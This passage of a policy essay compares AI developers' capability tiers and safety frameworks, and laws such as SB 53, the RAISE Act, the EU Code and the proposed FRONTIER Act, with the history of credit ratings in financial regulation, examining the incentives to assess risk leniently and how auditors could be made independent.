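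The consequences also threatened to distort the assessment. Karnofsky felt that Anthropic's judgement of risk was "subject to distortive pressures". GovAI reports the same concern as one of the company's reasons for the rewrite: crossing a higher threshold would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed. This is the closest AI equivalent to Kisgen's finding about companies near a boundary. Developers rarely admit to such an incentive, though it doesn't show that Anthropic got any particular assessment wrong.

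Replacing lists with arguments lowers the cliff but makes the standard harder to check. An auditor can confirm that two people must approve any access to model weights, whereas whether an argument is "strong" is a matter of opinion. Anthropic accepts that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Lists still suit safeguards that a developer needs soon and already understands, though they work badly for safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build.

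### The case for a sharp boundary

Some people inside Anthropic think the step at ASL-3 did a great deal of good. The company had hoped from the start that its policy would be a "forcing function" that kept busy teams from putting off safeguards by making them a condition of launching a model. In its 2026 review, Anthropic concluded that this had worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed increasingly accurate weapons classifiers at a reasonable cost.

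Karnofsky explains why a softer target might have failed. Making a model hard to trick takes a good classifier and the cooperation of people in different departments who have other priorities. Engineers have to build the classifier into every product and keep it cheap to run. Other staff have to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocks, decide who deserves an exemption and persuade partner companies that sell the model to apply the same protection. If only some of them do their part, the model remains easy to misuse. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached its present level of protection without something very like the policy.

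A gradual scale sets no deadline for the work. A team that is slightly behind at a score of 85 can be slightly further behind at 90 without anyone having to stop a launch. The table's gradual design assumes that the developer spends the right amount at every score, but a developer is less likely to do so without a deadline.

The evidence on security is more mixed. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy such large files and would probably be caught. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on protecting weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company safer in general. A sharp boundary directs work towards the measures listed in the standard, which is valuable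 only if those are the right measures.

This evidence comes from people describing their own policy, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. Karnofsky is still credible because, in the same account, he criticises the policy and doubts whether the protection against misuse was worth all the effort. The boundary led to work at ASL-3, where the standard was specific and achievable, but at ASL-4, where the standard was neither, the boundary mostly discouraged people and gave them a reason to assess risk leniently.

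A framework can keep most of the pressure on developers to finish the required work, and remove much of the incentive to score just below a threshold, by using several smaller steps, each with its own deadline and a standard that the developer knows how to meet. In the table, four steps reduce the reward for scoring two points lower from $20 million to $5 million, and each step still has a date by which someone has to show that the work is finished. In a small example of this approach, Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to limit further training of a model just below a threshold until the ASL-3 measures were ready.

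Smaller steps don't stop a developer from lowering a standard shortly before it applies. Cotton-Barratt's comment period would help, and so would a rule that a developer can weaken a safeguard only for models it has not yet begun to test. Anthropic's current framework partly addresses the problem by setting nonbinding public safety goals and promising to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because the company can't achieve them.

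## Whether laws should refer to tiers

A developer that sets both its capability tiers and the safeguards each tier requires can weaken either. A legislature could prevent this by writing the tiers into law and requiring stronger safeguards for models in higher tiers, whatever the developer prefers. American financial regulators wrote credit ratings into their rules for about eighty years, and since 2010 they have been trying to remove them.

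### How American rules came to depend on ratings

In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency let national banks carry bonds rated BBB or better at cost, but made them record lower-rated bonds at market prices. Five years later, bank regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds, as defined by "recognized rating manuals". The manuals gave regulators thousands of credit judgements they could not have made themselves.

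In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied brokers' capital requirements to the ratings of the bonds they held. It had to specify whose ratings counted so that brokers couldn't look for the most lenient agency, so it created a class of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" and put Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it. Lawrence White's *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) reports that the SEC recognised only four more firms over the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the total to three again by the end of 2000. From 1991, money market funds could put no more than 5% of their assets into short-term debt below the top grade.

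Basel II, the international banking agreement of 2004, went further. Under its standard method, a bank multiplied each loan by a risk weight and held capital of at least 8% of the result. *Bank Regulation, Credit Ratings, and Systematic Risk* (Iannotta and Pennacchi, 2013) gives the weights for lending to companies.

| Borrower's rating | Risk weight | Minimum capital for a $100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
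| AAA to AA- | 20% | $1.6 million |
| A+ to A- | 50% | $4 million |
| BBB+ to BB- | 100% | $8 million |
| Below BB- | 150% | $12 million |

A one-notch downgrade from A- to BBB+ doubled the capital a bank needed, while a further five-notch downgrade to BB- did not change the requirement. American regulators never applied this table to ordinary company loans, but from 2002 they used ratings in a similar way for securitised debt, which consists of claims on a pool of loans.

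### Ratings as licences

In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the legal scholar Frank Partnoy noted that rating agencies were very profitable even though bond prices often moved before ratings did, which suggested that investors learned little from ratings. He argued that the agencies were selling "regulatory licences". A high rating let a bank or fund hold a bond that it otherwise couldn't hold, or could hold only with more capital. Borrowers would pay for this even if the rating gave investors no new information.

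Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) modeled this idea in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*. The following example simplifies their model and uses invented figures. An agency rates 100 bonds, and each borrower needs to raise $100. Sixty of the bonds are good and worth $106 each to investors, and forty are bad and worth $90 each. The agency can tell them apart only by examining them, which costs $1 per bond. An unexamined bond is worth $99.60 on average, so investors won't pay $100 for it. If the agency examines every bond and gives the top grade only to the good ones, it spends $100 and creates gains of $360, or $6 on each good bond. It can keep up to $260 of that as profit.

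Now suppose a rule makes every top-rated bond worth an extra b dollars to its buyer, because the buyer needs less capital. An agency that examines the bonds can earn 260 + 60b dollars. An agency that gives all 100 bonds the top grade without looking can earn 100b − 40 dollars. Once b exceeds $7.50, the agency earns more by not examining the bonds, so it stops. Investors know that the grade is uninformative and pay for the legal benefit.

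If the bonds were more complicated and cost $3 each to examine, the agency would stop examining them at a legal benefit of only $2.50. Opp and colleagues find that benefits too small to make the agency stop can make ratings more or less informative, but always increase the number of highly rated bonds.

### Evidence that the legal benefit has a price

When Moody's split its grades in 1982, it gave investors new information without changing the rules. By contrast, in February 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), which was already rating many American companies. DBRS's ratings of those companies did not change that day, but they began to count under the rules.

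*Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) found that bond yields then moved towards the level implied by the DBRS rating. A DBRS rating one notch better than a company's other ratings reduced the company's borrowing cost by 0.39 percentage points, or about $2 million a year on $500 million of debt.

The effect of recognition on yields came mainly from DBRS's better ratings, and it was larger near the investment-grade line, where a favourable rating had the most legal value. If recognition had only made investors pay more attention to DBRS, its worse ratings should have raised yields about as much as its better ones lowered them.

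### Taking risk within a tier

A rule that treats every bond in a tier alike also encourages investors to choose the riskiest ones. Suppose two bonds have the same rating, but one pays half a percentage point more because it is riskier than the rating suggests. A bank that buys $1 billion of the higher-paying bond instead of the other earns an extra $5 million a year. At a risk weight of 100%, it needs $80 million of capital either way, so its yearly return on that capital is 6.25 percentage points higher.

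Capital rules for American insurers sort bonds into a few classes by rating. Becker and Ivashina (2015), in *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, found that within a class, insurers favoured bonds that had higher yields and cost more to insure against default. The tendency was strongest during economic expansions and among insurers with little capital to spare. The bonds they chose did not earn more on average, but their returns varied more.

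Hilscher and Wilson found that ratings partly reflect a company's tendency to fail when others are failing. Iannotta and Pennacchi examined 3,924 bonds issued between 1999 and 2010 and found that ratings reflect this tendency much less than bond yields do. Among bonds with the same rating, those most exposed to the general economy paid noticeably higher yields, while risks specific to one company did not affect yields. A bank that picked the highest-yielding bonds in each Basel class would therefore hold many bonds likely to fail in the same recession, and if many banks did so, they could all fail together.

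Iannotta and Pennacchi could not see what individual banks held, so they show that the opportunity existed but not how many banks took it. They do cite a 2008 report to shareholders in which the Swiss bank UBS named overreliance on ratings as a main cause of its losses. UBS had used ratings to decide which historical prices to feed into its risk calculations.

A law that attached a fixed list of safeguards to a capability tier would create the same opportunity. The weakest and strongest models in the tier would need the same protections, so a developer could make a model more capable, and earn more from it, without being legally required to add safeguards until the model reached the next tier. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk avoids this in principle.

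### Inflated ratings before 2008

The largest failure of ratings involved collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools many loans or bonds and divides the income into layers called tranches. The top tranche gets paid first, so it can be much safer than the underlying loans or bonds. Its rating depends on how much of the pool it covers. Arrangers want the AAA tranche to be as large as possible because AAA debt is the easiest to sell.

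Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the AAA tranches of 916 CDOs with the sizes supported by a leading agency's model. The agency often approved larger tranches than the model supported. The usual reasons for an adjustment, such as the quality of the CDO's manager, explained little of the difference. The adjustments were largest where the model supported the smallest AAA tranches, as one would expect if the agency was aiming for a size its clients wanted. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA.

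The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

#### Legal reliance, issuer payment or error?

Some of the failure was honest error. Suppose a pool contains two loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if both default. The chance of a loss is 1% if the defaults are independent, but 10% if the loans always default together. The agencies had little data on how mortgages would behave in a nationwide fall in house prices, and a modest mistake about this made the top tranches look far too safe. But error can't explain the adjustments Griffin and Tang found, since the agency made them after running its model.

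Charging issuers gave the agencies a reason to rate generously. Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P also charged them, its ratings rose to match. The increase was concentrated among bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

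Because regulations relied on credit ratings, buyers had a reason to accept generous ones. In 2002 American regulators sharply reduced the capital that banks had to hold against AAA and AA securities backed by commercial mortgages. Stanton and Wallace (2018), in *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage*, found that yields on these securities then fell relative to corporate bonds. There was no such fall for lower-rated securities, whose capital requirements had not been eased in the same way.

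Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up far better in the crisis than ratings of securitised debt, although issuers paid for both and the same kinds of rules referred to both. Issuer payment and legal reliance were therefore not enough on their own to cause the collapse. Securitised debt was also complex and had a short record, and a few large arrangers brought the agencies much of their business. The model by Opp and colleagues predicts that ratings are most inflated where assets are hardest to examine.

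Capability assessments resemble securitised debt in all these respects. The tests are new, severe harms are too rare to validate them, and only a few developers would pay for them. A legal benefit that did little damage in corporate bonds could therefore do much more damage if it depended on an AI tier.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, gave federal agencies a year to find every rule that relied on credit ratings, then required them to remove the references and substitute their own standards of creditworthiness. In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators, central banks and finance ministries from major economies, published principles under which authorities should remove references to ratings wherever possible, and banks and investors should make their own credit assessments. Banks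 and investors could still consult ratings but should not act on a rating alone.

Removing references to credit ratings from the rules was easier than finding a substitute for them. National banks can now buy a bond as investment grade if they judge that the issuer has adequate capacity to repay. That judgment requires thought, but a small bank may do little more than look up the rating. American capital rules apply a 100% risk weight to nearly all loans to companies, so a $100 million loan requires $8 million of capital whether the borrower's credit is excellent or weak. The rules no longer depend on rating agencies, but a single wide tier gives banks even more room to choose risky borrowers than narrower tiers would.

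Some economists worried that borrowers would stop buying ratings once the rules no longer required them. Kurlat and Veldkamp (2011) modelled this in *De-regulating Markets for Financial Information*. If many investors might buy a bond, enough of them will pay for a rating themselves. If there are few, each has to hold much of the bond, so a rating raises its price a lot and the borrower pays for it. If the number of investors is in between, some hope to learn from market prices what others paid to find out, and nobody may buy a rating.

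More surprisingly, in the model, borrowers and investors usually don't want the requirement back either. Borrowers can buy a rating whenever it is worth having. Each investor likes to know more, but when all investors know more, the bond becomes safer and pays less.

This second result doesn't carry over to AI. In Kurlat and Veldkamp's model, the people who lack information bear the risk, and their returns compensate them for it. People harmed by a dangerous AI system get no such compensation. The free-riding does carry over, since everyone can benefit from a published evaluation and nobody in particular has a reason to pay for it. This is a reason to require developers to publish assessments, even if no rule grants a benefit based on the result.

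#### The insurers' experiment

State regulators supervise American insurers, and section 939A binds only federal agencies. But the states' joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), had already replaced ratings for mortgage-backed securities. From the end of 2009 it hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate losses on securities backed by home mortgages, and a year later it hired BlackRock to do the same for commercial mortgages. This moved the choice of assessor from the firms being assessed to the regulators.

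The new method also compared expected losses with the security's value in the insurer's accounts. Suppose a security was supposed to pay $100, PIMCO's model projected that it would pay $70, and the insurer had already written it down to $65. The security would have received a poor rating because it would probably not pay the full $100. The new method put it in the safest class because the insurer was not expected to lose any more on it.

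This makes some sense, because the insurer has already absorbed a $35 loss. But $70 is only an average, and if the security returns $50, the insurer loses another $15 with almost no capital set aside. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, estimated that insurers needed less than $4 billion of capital against these securities in 2012, compared with about $19 billion if the old system had continued.

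*Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2022) found that, after the reform, insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets. This reduced forced selling, which had been a serious fault of the old rules. But insurers also increased their purchases of risky new mortgage securities, and the insurers with the least spare capital did so most. In the same reform, regulators had replaced a compromised measure with a more independent one and made the requirement much weaker.

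#### Private ratings

For most other bonds, the capital insurers must hold still depends on ratings, and more of those ratings are now private, meaning that the agency gives them to the borrower and its lenders without publishing them. The NAIC counted 2,850 privately rated securities held by insurers in 2019 and 8,152 in 2023. When its staff assessed about a hundred such securities, the private ratings were on average between two and three notches higher than the staff's. The sample was small and probably unrepresentative, and the staff could have been too harsh. Outside analysts can't check whether the private ratings are too high, because they can't see them.

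The NAIC responded by restoring some judgement. Under a procedure that took effect in January 2026, its staff can challenge a rating that appears to be three or more notches too high, and can eventually stop an insurer from using it to calculate capital. The regulator still relies on outside ratings for most securities, but it needs enough expertise of its own to recognise a bad one.

### AI laws that make a developer follow its own tiers

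California and New York have taken a different approach from the old financial rules. Their laws require a large developer to publish a framework with its own thresholds and comply with it. The laws themselves contain no capability tiers.

California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. Under the law, a developer's framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". It must also describe the safeguards that follow from the assessment. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

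The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, describes thresholds in nearly the same words. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and requires the framework to describe the developer's approach "in detail". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed in March gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. That department also supervises insurers, so it has long experience with rules that depend on ratings.

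Neither law attaches a consequence to a particular tier. But if a developer's framework requires strong safeguards for models classed as High, the developer breaks the law if it classes a model as High and doesn't apply those safeguards. The developer has no such duty if it classes the model below High, and developers classify their own models.

Both laws limit this by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although they exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer could therefore honestly apply a lenient threshold without breaking the law, though hiding its test results would probably be illegal.

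Legally requiring developers to keep their promises may also discourage them from making ambitious ones. The attorney general can enforce a specific commitment only if the framework contains one, which gives developers an incentive to stay vague. Anthropic made some of its safety goals nonbinding in February 2026, weeks after California's law took effect. It gave other reasons for the change, and the timing alone doesn't show that the law influenced it.

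The laws also don't stop late changes. In both states, a developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Under this rule, Anthropic could have published its May 2025 change to the ASL-3 security standard as late as 22 days after the safeguards took effect. The comment period that Cotton-Barratt suggested would close this gap.

It is also unclear how serious a harm the thresholds must address. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A developer could set its thresholds for the larger harms, follow them exactly, and still leave out many incidents the laws cover.

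### The European code

The European Union comes closer to specifying tiers. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and providers can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A provider that signs the safety chapter has to write a framework and, for each systemic risk, normally define measurable tiers based on what its models can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider also estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached, and leaves a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

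The requirement for an unreached tier addresses a problem OpenAI now has, since Astra is already in the company's top cybersecurity tier. A signatory in that position would have to define another tier or justify a different way of judging the risk.

Providers still choose where the boundaries go, and what they must do after crossing one depends largely on their own frameworks. A provider that follows the Code as a whole can demonstrate compliance more easily whichever tier its model is in, so this legal benefit gives it no reason to prefer a low tier. The Commission can also reject a weak framework, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

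### Thresholds that the laws do set

All these laws use numerical thresholds to decide whom they cover. The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. These thresholds work mechanically, but their advantage over ratings is that an auditor can check a count of operations and no one has to be paid for an opinion.

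The weakness of compute thresholds is that the number of operations needed for a given ability keeps falling. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Either model would be as capable as the original but well below the American threshold.

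California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A proposed federal law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but would let officials only raise it. Raising it makes sense if ordinary models start to exceed the threshold. If more efficient training lets highly capable models stay below the threshold, it needs to be lowered, which would take another act of Congress.

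### Certifiers whom developers choose and pay

California and New York ask developers to describe how they use outside assessors but don't require an audit. An earlier version of California's bill would have required annual audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the delay was meant to give a new industry of AI auditors time to grow. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that Illinois legislators have since passed a bill that requires independent audits.

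Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to report whether they had followed their frameworks. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the framework itself and the developer's handling of risk were adequate.

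The verifier's task would be much harder than the auditor's. The bill defines protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Koessler and colleagues saw regulators as the most legitimate judges of that balance. Under the bill, a private organisation would judge it for the company that pays its fees, though it would use methods the government had approved.

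Supporters of private verification, such as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, argue that private verifiers would understand the technology better than a government agency would and that competition would keep their standards current. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* presents this case but objects that a verifier chosen and paid by developers has a financial reason to be lenient.

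Research on ratings supports the objection, including its point about competition. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch gained market share, its rivals Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted default less well. If clients choose their assessor, assessors can compete by being lenient as easily as by being accurate.

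Under the bill, neither the annual auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. They would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The Department of Commerce could order extra assessments at any time, and would revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

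These rules don't remove a verifier's incentive to keep its clients. S&P rates thousands of companies, so losing one has little effect on its income. Very few developers would be large enough to need a verifier, so each verifier might have only a few clients. A verifier with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if either left. Banning payment by results doesn't help if the verifier loses next year's contract because of an unfavourable report.

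#### Should a certifier be liable?

The bill would also protect a licensed verifier from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

The credit industry shows what can happen without such protection. The Dodd-Frank Act made rating agencies liable, as experts, for ratings that appeared in the official documents for a bond sale. In July 2010 the agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings in those documents. Issuers of publicly registered asset-backed securities had to include a rating, so new sales stopped until the SEC waived the requirement.

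In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found that the threat of penalties did not make corporate ratings more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings. In AI, where a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, a more cautious certifier might be welcome. But if liability drove verifiers out of the market, nobody would be left to do the assessments the law required.

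AI Frontiers' essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to judge carefully. This works best for moderate harms that happen often enough for insurers to price. Insurers have no better record of AI catastrophes than anyone else, and an insurer couldn't cover a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars. It would have no financial reason to be careful about losses beyond what it could pay.

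#### Taking the choice away from the client

Another remedy is to let someone other than the company being assessed choose the assessor. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securitised debt, but the final law only ordered a study, and the SEC never adopted the idea.

The best test comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Auditors under that system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported far more truthfully,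 and the plants then polluted less.

In the experiment, a second team could check a chimney's emissions reading by measuring again the next day, but a verifier's opinion that a framework is adequate cannot be checked this way. The experiment is therefore better evidence for assigning the people who run capability tests, which others can repeat, than for assigning those who judge whether a risk is worth taking. There are also few qualified AI evaluators, and drawing at random from three firms would protect their independence less than drawing from hundreds.

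### How close the AI rules come to mechanical reliance

A rule relies mechanically on a tier if the tier alone determines a legal outcome and no official has to judge the risk. The table compares the rules on this point and includes two state measures that AI Frontiers describes.

| Rule | Who sets the capability tiers | Who checks | Legal effect of a favourable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer | No audit required | Developer avoids the safeguards it promised for higher tiers |
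| New York RAISE Act | Developer | No audit required | Same as California |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, within the Code's conditions | Outside evaluators in many cases | Depends mainly on the developer's framework |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developer, within federal minimum rules | Auditor and, for the largest, a licensed verifier, both hired by the developer | No automatic protection from liability |
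| California SB 813 (failed) | Accredited private body sets standards | The same kind of body | Protection from some lawsuits |
| Connecticut pilot | Approved verifiers assess companies | Up to five verifiers | Some help in court |

California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't rely on tiers mechanically, because they don't treat a developer's tier as proof that a model is safe. Their weakness is almost the opposite of that of the old bank rules, which gave ratings too much authority. The state laws enforce a developer's framework with no check on whether its thresholds are sound.

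The FRONTIER Act's strongest provision avoids mechanical reliance. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk and giving written reasons. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it within 72 hours, but the Secretary would still decide. A provisional order, which needs only a preliminary finding, would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding based on current facts, so an outdated judgement could not stay in force unnoticed.

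The bill's minimum requirements for frameworks are harder to assess, because officials would write them only after it passes, within 180 days. The officials could ask for better explanations or prescribe thresholds for everyone. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas, but the word "new" makes it unclear how much of the California and New York laws would survive. All of this remains hypothetical. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to committee on 23 July, and Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor.

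SB 813 came closest to a licence in Partnoy's sense. It would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body that they would typically have chosen and paid. Developers would have wanted the certificate for that protection even if it revealed nothing about safety. Connecticut's pilot offers a smaller benefit, since certification helps a company in court without fully shielding it, and a judge can still look at the evidence.

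A government can also create this kind of reliance without passing an AI law. If a ministry bought only models that their developers classed as below High, each developer would have a reason to keep its models in that class. The ministry would also be treating different classifications as equivalent, because OpenAI's High, Google's critical capability levels and Anthropic's thresholds mark different abilities. The rating agencies, by contrast, all claimed to measure whether borrowers would repay.
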